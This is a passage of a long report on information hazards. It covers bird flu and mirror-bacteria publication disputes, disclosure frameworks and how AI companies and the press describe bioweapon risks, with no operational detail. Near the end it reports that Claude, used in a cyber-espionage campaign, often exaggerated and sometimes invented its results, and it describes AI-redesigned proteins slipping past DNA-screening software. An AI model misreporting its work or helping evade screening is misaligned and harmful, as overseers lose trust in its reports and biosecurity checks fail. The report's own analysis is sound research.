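Davis Kingsley argues in an online essay that some attacks never happen only because the people who might carry them out have not thought of them. One of his examples is from 1982, when someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol on American shop shelves and killed seven people. Copycats later killed others, and Kingsley cites a claim in *Time* magazine that there were hundreds of similar attacks. The opportunity had existed for years, so he infers that news of the first case gave others the idea. Like a count of anthrax incidents, the figure of hundreds may be inflated by heightened attention, because worried customers look harder at a damaged bottle.

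His other example is the use of vehicles to attack crowds. Manufacturers had mass-produced trucks for about a century before such attacks became common, and Kingsley sees no recent improvement in trucks that would explain the change. He believes earlier terrorists, such as the anarchists who bombed Wall Street in 1920, would have used vehicles if they had thought of it. He thinks attackers tend to be "cunning but unimaginative". Very few of them may therefore know about an idea in a public report, and repeating it online can bring it to someone who would act on it.

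Several readers disagreed. One recalled that journalists and bloggers had openly discussed attacks of this kind between 2001 and 2005, with no noticeable effect. If attackers had lacked only the idea, the attacks should have started then. This counts against Kingsley's view, though the people who later carried out such attacks may never have read those discussions.

Other readers questioned whether the attacks were new, pointing to earlier vehicle attacks, some of which had received little attention as terrorism. Kingsley noted that attackers in Israel had used vehicles earlier and that the Islamic State might have copied them. This supports his view that attackers imitate, but it also means they may have learned from an attack rather than from a discussion of one.

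The same reader who recalled the early discussions suggested that ideology mattered more. Al-Qaeda wanted spectacular attacks on symbolic targets and might have considered a few deaths in a street an embarrassment after September 11. The Islamic State was willing to encourage almost any kind of killing, and it had many sympathisers in Europe. Another reader thought that tighter surveillance and controls on bomb-making materials had made other attacks harder, so vehicles became more attractive. Either change could have caused the increase even if every attacker had known about the method for years.

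Another reply was that attackers need proof that a method works more than they need ideas. Many methods sound possible, but someone who expects only one chance will be reluctant to try one that nobody has used. A successful attack followed by heavy coverage removes that doubt. This fits the Tylenol case at least as well as Kingsley's explanation does, because the news in 1982 gave readers both the idea and the proof. It also fits the history of suicide methods, which spread after reports of actual deaths. The Zawahiri memo supports Kingsley, since the warnings Zawahiri described were about something the enemy feared might happen. Tenet's explanation, based on the Tokyo attack, would favour Kingsley's critics.

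Successful attacks also persuade defenders to act. After the Tylenol deaths, drug companies added tamper-resistant seals and the US government made product tampering a federal crime. In the 1970s a hijacker tried to crash an airliner into the White House, and a best-selling 1994 novel featured a pilot who crashed one into the US Capitol. Neither led to the changes that followed the September 11 attacks. Until then, airline crews continued to cooperate with hijackers because most hijackings had ended without many deaths.

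Whether publicity does more good than harm therefore depends partly on whether someone can fix the weakness it exposes. A few companies could change how they packaged painkillers, and customers needed to know about the danger in the meantime, but nobody can quickly protect every crowded street. Kingsley accepts that people need to discuss such weaknesses with trusted colleagues who can prepare defences, but he objects to discussing them openly.

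A person who decides to drive into a crowd or post a hoax letter already has nearly everything the act requires, so news of such acts can plausibly lead to imitation within days. Someone who wants a real anthrax weapon still needs specialists, money and years of undisturbed work. We should therefore expect publicity about anthrax to produce many hoaxes, a few serious attempts and very few successes, which makes a rise in hoaxes a poor measure of the danger of mass deaths.

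That expectation depends on the work remaining difficult. Harmouch argues that cheaper laboratory tools and AI systems that can give instructions are making it easier, and that al-Qaeda again has places where it can experiment unseen. If this is right, people who hear a warning now face fewer obstacles to acting on it, and the failure of a programme that had a few thousand dollars in 1999 is less reassuring than it was.

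## How biologists have published dangerous findings

The officials who warned about anthrax drew attention to a weapon that already existed. A biologist who publishes a dangerous new result may also reveal how to reproduce it, and other scientists may need that information to prepare a defence. The best-known dispute over how to handle such a result concerned bird flu.

### The bird flu papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

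The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review both papers. According to official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board unanimously advised publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to limit the data hazard and accept the idea hazard. Fouchier had already announced the result, and health officials needed to know that the virus could adapt to mammals.

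This plan depended on getting the missing details to the scientists who track flu viruses, and the government said it was working on a secure way to do so. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause the most contentious experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. By late March there was still no system for sharing the details privately, so the practical choice was to show them to everyone or to almost no one.

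The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised papers, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what Fouchier had made. The majority thought his altered viruses did not appear both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not soon help anyone cause a pandemic. The minority thought they appeared about as lethal as the original strain, which kills people. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Six members read the revision and still considered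 it an immediate danger.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They added that too much attention to the laboratory mutations might distract from more important ones in nature.

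The majority also had a diplomatic reason. Countries where H5N1 circulates supply the samples that flu research depends on, and they might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding results that could protect them. This is a strong argument against censoring a paper about a natural disease, but it would be much weaker for a paper about a weapon that does not exist in nature.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is known to have used either to cause harm, but that is weak evidence about the risk. Even if publication had created an alarming 5 percent chance of an attack each year, the chance of going 14 years without one would still be about even.

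The dispute made the papers famous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that a late public quarrel over secrecy can make things worse, because it draws attention to the hazard and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. One journal publisher, the American Society for Microbiology, has since moved such arguments out of public view. Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the board, told a later National Academies meeting that the society had created a committee to examine worrying papers, and that the committee had asked for changes but had not rejected any paper on security grounds.

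### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that such a bacterium could infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. They thought building one would take at least a decade.

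The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published a short article and a technical report of about 300 pages. They asked researchers not to try to create the bacteria and funders not to fund such work, but they did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. An early warning makes such restraint easier, because few careers or companies yet depend on making the bacteria. Fouchier's reviewers, by contrast, had to decide what to do with an experiment that was already finished.

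A warning can also attract people who want to do harm, as the Zawahiri memo indicates. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) wrote for people new to the field, illustrates this danger with an imaginary weapon that accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over 30 years. If others would discover the weapon in ten years anyway, announcing it today increases the world's exposure from 20 years to 30. This raises the risk from the weapon by half, and the total risk by 2.5 percent. Bakerlee and Alexanian describe the increase as 2.5 percentage points, which would be right only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. If the total risk were 10 percent, the increase would be 0.25 percentage points.

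The same reasoning favours the mirror bacteria warning. Nobody could build the bacteria for perhaps ten years, so the extra years of publicity carry less risk than they would for a weapon someone could build now. The warning might still persuade a government to start a secret programme, and 300 pages on feasibility could save that programme some work.

The Guardian ran a headline about an "unprecedented risk" to life on Earth, although it also reported that building a mirror microbe would probably take at least ten years. In 2025 the warning led to international conferences in Paris and Manchester, where scientists discussed which steps toward a mirror organism they should avoid. Agreeing on those steps is harder than agreeing not to build the organism, since some of the early steps have legitimate uses. A voluntary agreement also would not restrain a laboratory that rejected it.

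### Tiered access to a study of DNA screening

The bird flu board wanted a way to share details with only some scientists. *Science* accepted such an arrangement in October 2025, for a paper by researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them. Before publication, they warned the software's developers, most of whom improved their programs, though the improved versions still missed a small share of the designs.

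The published paper describes the problem and the general result. IBBIS, an international nonprofit that works on biosecurity, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by how much harm they could do. Applicants give their identity, institution and reason for wanting the material, and biosecurity experts review the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also allows for material to be released if it stops being dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

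This system suits the subject because defenders could fix much of the weakness before attackers heard about it. The weakness was in software, and Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that weaknesses in biology are usually far harder to repair. But a scientist without a well-known employer may find it harder to get approval, and a private organisation decides who may check a published result. Confidentiality agreements may deter a careless user, but they can't retrieve a file once someone has leaked it.

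The choice of reviewers also affects how much reaches the public. At a National Academies meeting, James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience described a report that his company had drafted with Microsoft about a pilot project. Reviewers differed widely in how much risk they would accept, and the most cautious could have outsized influence when editors removed material until everyone was satisfied. A group therefore tends to publish too little when any member can block publication. Bakerlee and Alexanian describe the opposite problem, in which 24 people keep a dangerous idea to themselves but the 25th publishes it. This means that a group tends to publish too much when any member can publish alone.

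### How to weigh a disclosure

Lewis and colleagues think the usual question, whether to be open or secret, is too simple. They propose three principles:

- predict which work is likely to produce hazardous information before doing it;
- estimate how much the information would help people with good and bad intentions;
- release it in the way that most disadvantages those with bad intentions.

The first principle would have helped with bird flu, because the experiments were meant to find out whether the virus could spread between mammals. Lewis and colleagues suggest judging how hazardous a result might be by asking how much it adds to what is already public. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to publish. That piece may be a practical skill that papers seldom describe, or a general technique that makes many projects easier,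 rather than an experimental result.

How much a published result helps attackers also depends on who they are. A few sophisticated governments could probably discover an easy result themselves, so publishing it would help them little, but it could help many less capable people who would never have found it. Fouchier told AFP, in *Killer flu virus threat over-hyped* (2011), that recreating his virus would take highly skilled people, a very large team and specialised facilities. If so, his paper would mainly have helped governments or large organisations, though laboratory work may become easier with time.

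Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing bird flu research may help someone who wants to cause a pandemic, while secrecy makes it harder to prepare for a natural one. They also describe a case in which secrecy probably did harm. In 2013, scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which kept other groups from working on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually examined the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

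In this case, the scientists' caution prolonged the uncertainty about the toxin. That complicates another of Lewis and colleagues' suggestions, that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. Sharing the sequence early with a few independent laboratories might have corrected the mistake without making the sequence public.

NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, which it excerpted from a 2007 report, is closer to a checklist. "Dual use" means that research could serve good or harmful purposes. The board asks how new the information is, how much skill it would take to misuse, how soon that could happen and whether countermeasures exist. It then divides the decision into three parts:

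- content, which researchers can publish as it is, publish with added context, or modify by removing technical details;
- timing, since they can publish at once or wait until an agreed condition makes the information less dangerous;
- distribution, which can be unlimited, restricted to people who need the information, or stopped altogether.

The board says restrictions should be rare, and that scientists should consider the risks well before they write a paper, because they also reveal results in funding applications, seminars and posters. Nobody followed that advice with bird flu, and Fouchier had already described the result at a conference by the time the board reviewed the papers.

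### RAND's disclosure framework

In October 2025 Atanda and colleagues turned these general questions into a procedure for RAND's own biosecurity research. It works as follows:

1. While preparing a proposal, the project leader fills in a ten-question form, which usually takes less than half an hour. It asks whether the project could reveal or worsen a hazard, who might exploit the information, how serious the harm could be and what benefits the information might have. If the leader sees no hazard, most of the form can stay blank.
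2. Managers decide whether to approve the project and what precautions it needs. They can ask a review board with outside experts for advice.
3. Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint, the team completes a second form with 16 questions. Four answers give scores for likelihood, from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and four give scores for impact, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).
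4. The team averages each set of scores, converts the averages into "anchored" scores and finds the project's place on a five-by-five matrix. The matrix assigns it to one of four risk groups.
5. At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again to catch hazards that nobody expected.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
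| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without the methods, sensitive data or other hazardous information |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact is in the intermediate group. Managers give the most weight to this group, but they also consider the project's benefits and the team's written answers.

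Repeating the review is the framework's best feature, because scientists often cannot predict what they will find. The scores are less convincing. Atanda and colleagues took the likelihood scale from an American intelligence standard with seven ranges and merged the lowest two, so the bottom range now runs up to 20 percent. A project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths therefore gets the same score as one with a 1 in 10 chance, although the expected deaths are 100 for the first and 100,000 for the second. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend calculating the expected harm directly for unlikely but severe events.

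Averaging can also hide a serious answer. If a team scores one impact question 5 and the other three 1, the average is 2. Unless the anchoring step corrects this, a catastrophic answer could end up in the same column as four fairly mild ones.

The framework also relies on researchers to notice hazards in projects they want to carry out. Managers check the forms and outside experts can only advise, but the organisation makes every decision itself. Atanda and colleagues tested the questions in an exercise and on existing RAND projects, which can show whether the forms are workable but not whether they prevent misuse. They say laboratories would probably need a more extensive procedure.

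Even so, something like this is useful to researchers outside government. One expert interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* said people on government contracts have rules for classifying a weakness they discover, and others need guidelines too. Another complained that when they began working in biosecurity, secrecy made it surprisingly hard even to define the problem.

### American policy since bird flu

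The United States issued a policy on dual-use research in March 2012, during the bird flu dispute, and added rules in 2014 and 2017. In May 2024 it announced a broader policy covering both dangerous research and pathogens that experiments might make more likely to cause a pandemic. On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

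The deadline fell in early September 2025. Atanda and colleagues list policies only through June of that year and treat the order as the only current one, so researchers need to check whether a replacement is in force before relying on the 2024 definitions. Atanda and colleagues also note that the review process covers only federally funded research, and that the board found in 2023 that earlier rules had caught only a small fraction of the relevant projects.

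Private funders have started to write their own rules. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, helps funders quickly identify risky proposals. Its first question is whether the research takes place entirely on a computer. If it does, funders have to use other guidelines, because NTI was still developing its own for computational work. Those guidelines need to cover work like the DNA-screening study, whose hazard lay largely in data and code.

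### Tone and prominence

Most of these rules concern how much detail to publish, when and to whom. Suicide reporting rules also cover a story's tone and how much attention it gets.

| Guidance | Detail | Timing | Audience | Tone and prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Weigh what each piece adds | Decide before the work starts | Consider checking who gets access | Consider not highlighting possible misuse |
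| NSABB's communication advice | Remove technical details if necessary | Delay if necessary | Restrict in rare cases | Avoid sensationalism and explain the benefits |
| Atanda and colleagues | Remove methods and data at intermediate risk | Review again before publication | Restrict at high risk | No specific rule |
| WHO's suicide rules | Leave out the method and place | No rule | No restriction | Avoid sensational language and prominent or repeated stories |

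NSABB comes closest to the suicide guidelines on tone, but for a different reason. It worries that sensational coverage will frighten the public and damage trust in science, and it does not discuss whether publicity might interest an attacker. Its remedies include editorials, press releases and, for the most important findings, press conferences. These could make the coverage calmer but much more prominent, and the suicide guidelines try to avoid prominence.

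Bakerlee and Alexanian pay more attention to prominence, warning against amplifying information that is public but obscure. They advise people to use well-known historical examples. When a discussion needs a future threat, they suggest an imaginary virus whose effects people can describe without speculating about its biology. They also suggest changing the subject without saying why, since an objection could draw attention to the hazard. This advice is for discussion groups, and a journalist could not follow all of it without misleading readers.

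Scientists also made alarming statements about bird flu themselves, which rules for journalists would not have prevented. In late 2011 Fouchier told Science that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The board's chair, Paul Keim, said he could not think of a scarier pathogen. The blog virology.ws blamed scientists, not the press, for the hype. On December 21, the day after the board's advice became public, Fouchier told AFP that the threat was "not as big as everybody thinks". A reporter who quoted him accurately both times would have published an alarming story and then a reassuring one about the same virus.

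## How AI companies and the press describe dangerous capabilities

Fouchier made something dangerous, tested it and then told the public how dangerous it was. AI companies do much the same when they release a powerful model, and most of what outsiders know about its dangers comes from the company's own report. These reports often claim that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

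An early claim of a dangerous capability came from drug research. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described a model that normally proposes new medicines and avoids toxic molecules. As an experiment, they made it look for toxic molecules instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, the model generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

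The researchers meant the paper as a warning, so they left out operational detail. They also made none of the molecules. In Bostrom's terms, they published the idea but withheld the data, as the board that reviewed the bird flu research had first proposed for those studies.

The Verge's headline reported 40,000 "new possible chemical weapons" in six hours, and many other outlets repeated the number. This was the number of molecules whose predicted toxicity passed a cut-off the researchers had chosen. Some of the molecules were already known, nobody tested the rest, and a toxic molecule is not a weapon until someone can make it, store it and spread it. The count also depended on how long the program ran. According to the review, the hazard lay in how easily the researchers redirected the model and how much it then produced, however toxic any particular molecule was, so a list of 4,000 would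 have been nearly as concerning.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

AI companies now release most major models with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what risks they found. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level the company had not applied to any earlier product. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It chose the rating as a precaution, because earlier models had come close to the threshold and the agent was slightly better.

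The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, although it and the earlier models all beat the human average of 40 percent. It corrected faulty laboratory instructions better than any earlier model, but scored below the median expert's 42 percent.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, gave the agent ten very hard questions. The agent answered four correctly, while an older model, o3, averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature, which was the agent's main new skill. The result therefore shows where the agent had improved, but it is a poor measure of how much it had improved overall.

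Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that had no safety training. They thought it would most help graduate students and other people with laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI's threshold describes novices. In their view, inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

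OpenAI kept a fuller report on its safeguards internal, partly because some of the detail could help attackers. It did publish SecureBio's finding that the agent was more accurate than earlier models at identifying the most effective ways to cause harm. The finding contains no method, but a would-be attacker could learn from it which product to try, so it may be an attention hazard.

### The same card in the press

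Journalists described the same card differently. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quoted OpenAI's caveat in full. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) said in its first sentence that the model "might" raise the risk, but omitted that word from the headline. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* called the agent a "high bio-risk tool".

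Fortune (2025) was careful at first, writing that the agent could "potentially" help novices, but then explained that the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to them. This presents the definition of the threshold as a finding about the agent, although OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence for such a finding.

OpenAI's wording made this mistake easy. On its scale, "High" is a level of capability that triggers safeguards, but most readers will take it as a measure of the danger. Readers also can't tell from the rating when OpenAI goes from suspecting a capability to having evidence of it, because the rating is the same in both cases. OpenAI used the same "no definitive evidence" wording when it released GPT-5 the following month.

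Specialists disagreed about the card too. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof and recommended its approach to other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post on the same card, objected that OpenAI had not said whether its "High" security controls were in place. It added that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

### The reports of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use an existing kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind.

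Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use and Mythos is available only to vetted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) covers a model for biology and drug development. The table compares the ratings in these and other cards with the doubts the companies expressed.

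| Date | Model | Company's rating | Doubt the company stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | No definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | Same wording |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as over the known-weapons threshold, but under the novel-weapons one | Hard to be fully confident about known weapons, and "much less clear" than before about novel ones |
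| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Over the known-weapons threshold, but under the novel-weapons one | "Some uncertainty" |
| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | High | The tests do not fully measure the ability to cause biological harm |

In June Anthropic also warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its best evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team had a biologist and someone skilled in using AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

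The result fits that reading, since if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a ranking at least this favourable to the generalists about one time in five. But every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The experts who graded the plans guessed that such work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

In a trial closer to the actual threat, five teams of three people used the model to plan a biological attack. On close examination, every plan had a critical gap. The teams said the model helped them least with production and with acquisition, the stage at which al-Qaeda's anthrax programme had failed. Anthropic reported that all five teams chose the same class of biological agent, but did not name the class. It also acknowledged that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

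*Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter's account of the release, reported that Anthropic believed the model could not substitute for human expertise in developing such weapons. The newsletter left out Anthropic's doubts about safety, which made it more reassuring than the card, where Anthropic wrote that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Several accounts of ChatGPT agent had done the opposite, leaving out OpenAI's doubts about the danger.

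Small changes in a company's own wording can mislead too. In June and July, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" its models as having known-weapons capabilities. In the summary of its September card, it "judged" that Mythos 5.1 had them. A reader can't tell from the verb whether new tests had settled the question or someone had shortened the sentence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an updated novel-weapons threshold among its changes, so anyone comparing verdicts over time needs to check that they refer to the same threshold.

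MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the September verdict, found that the verdict depended mostly on experts who had probed the model and judged its advice. There may have been fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Their opinions are useful for finding weaknesses, but a group that small can't establish how often the model would help.

Anthropic used firmer language for investors. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the company's October filing to sell shares. Anthropic wrote there that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people who want to make such weapons. Companies have a legal reason to describe risks broadly in these filings, because investors can sue over risks a company failed to mention, so journalists shouldn't treat the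 firmer wording as new evidence.

### Scores, refusals and corrections

GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how much a score can depend on what the company counts. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that the model has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only which questions the model will answer and who may use it, limiting access to approved organisations.

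Rosalind and Astra are versions of the same OpenAI model, with identical weights. On a test of dangerous biological knowledge, Rosalind refused 9.4 percent of the questions and got 78.3 percent right, while Astra refused 29.2 percent and got 63.3 percent right. The 15-point gap reflects differences in refusals, not in knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives Rosalind 85.0 percent. The company's guideline for "High" is 80 percent, so a headline could accurately report a score just under the guideline or, with the adjustment, one above it.

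On the same day, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's published biology scores from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because Astra had been able to search the web during that test, while the models it was compared with had not. The change is small, but the old figure was not a fair measure of progress over those models. Infobae reported both the correction and the limits of the tests, which shows that an ordinary news story can include them.

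OpenAI's newest tests focus even less on novices with bad intentions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes three of them from November. In one, the model has to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the others, it has to invent new methods for computational biology and carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. Using harmless substitutes lets a company publish results without describing a weapon, but readers then have to judge for themselves how far the skill would carry over to something dangerous.

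A card also describes a model only as it was at release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. In early November 2026, the share of benign questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. A journalist who relies on a months-old card may describe safeguards that have since changed.

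More independent testing would help, but the money for it may come from AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most of these tests measure what a model can answer. Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. Measuring it requires a comparison group. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and nobody did laboratory work.

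*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 people who had little or no experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

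| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows the outcome Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI. The estimate is very imprecise because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have missed a real doubling of the odds of success almost two times out of three.

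Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit. For completing all three core tasks, the same model puts the improvement at 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), well below the near tripling that multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would suggest. In the laboratory, people with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

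Judging by the trial, the AI models of mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat in making a virus, and probably did not make them several times as likely to succeed. A newspaper could understate this result by reporting that AI did not help novices, or overstate it by reporting that AI made them 40 percent more successful. The result is compatible with OpenAI's position that summer, when it took precautions without definitive evidence of a danger.

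Several features make the trial a poor guide to a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain dangerous material. They worked alone, for four hours a day, on separate tasks that they never had to combine. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, so users of the public versions would probably have had less help.

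The trial provides even less evidence about newer models. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Errors may be one reason the models did not help more. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Better models could remove that obstacle, but they would do less to make up for a lack of manual skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

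But the trial is also a reason to be careful with the high scores in recent system cards. AI models were already beating experts on written biology tests in 2025, but this did not lead to many more novices succeeding in the laboratory. No comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026 appears to have been published, so claims that current models give novices a large advantage depend on written tests, small exercises and expert opinion.

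Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing their trial, and the board authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the trial and had one representative on the board.

### Anthropic's espionage report

A company can also report what people have done with its models. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each operation.

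Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In its report, it described in general terms, for other defenders, the stages of the attack and what AI did in each. It also reported that the attackers had relied mainly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, and that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. Knowing about these errors helps in estimating how far such attacks could go without people to check the work.

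Security researchers complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses and file fingerprints that companies can use to search their own systems for the same intruders. Security firms routinely publish these indicators. The objection is a good one, because they help defenders and tell attackers little they don't already know. The details that Fouchier's reviewers debated, by contrast, could have helped both defenders and attackers.

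Critics also thought Anthropic had overstated how much the AI did by itself. Nobody outside the company could check its figure of 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the figure depends on what counts as work. Hackers have long used programs that send thousands of probes after a single command, so software was already performing nearly all the actions in such attacks years ago. Counting actions gives little weight to important decisions, such as choosing the targets and approving the theft of data.

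Anthropic corrected another number within a day or so. Its announcement first described thousands of requests per second, and the corrected version described thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate hundreds of times lower. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to get freely available models regulated. A commercial motive doesn't make the report false, but it is a reason to want independent evidence.

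Anthropic has since made a similar disclosure about biology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company's September 2026 statement that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording leaves open what the scientists intended, and CBS News kept the word "possible" in its headline. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* is similarly careful about AI systems that act by themselves. It reports no public evidence that one has ever started a biological weapons project, then argues that the risk is still serious.

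### Developers drawn in by warnings

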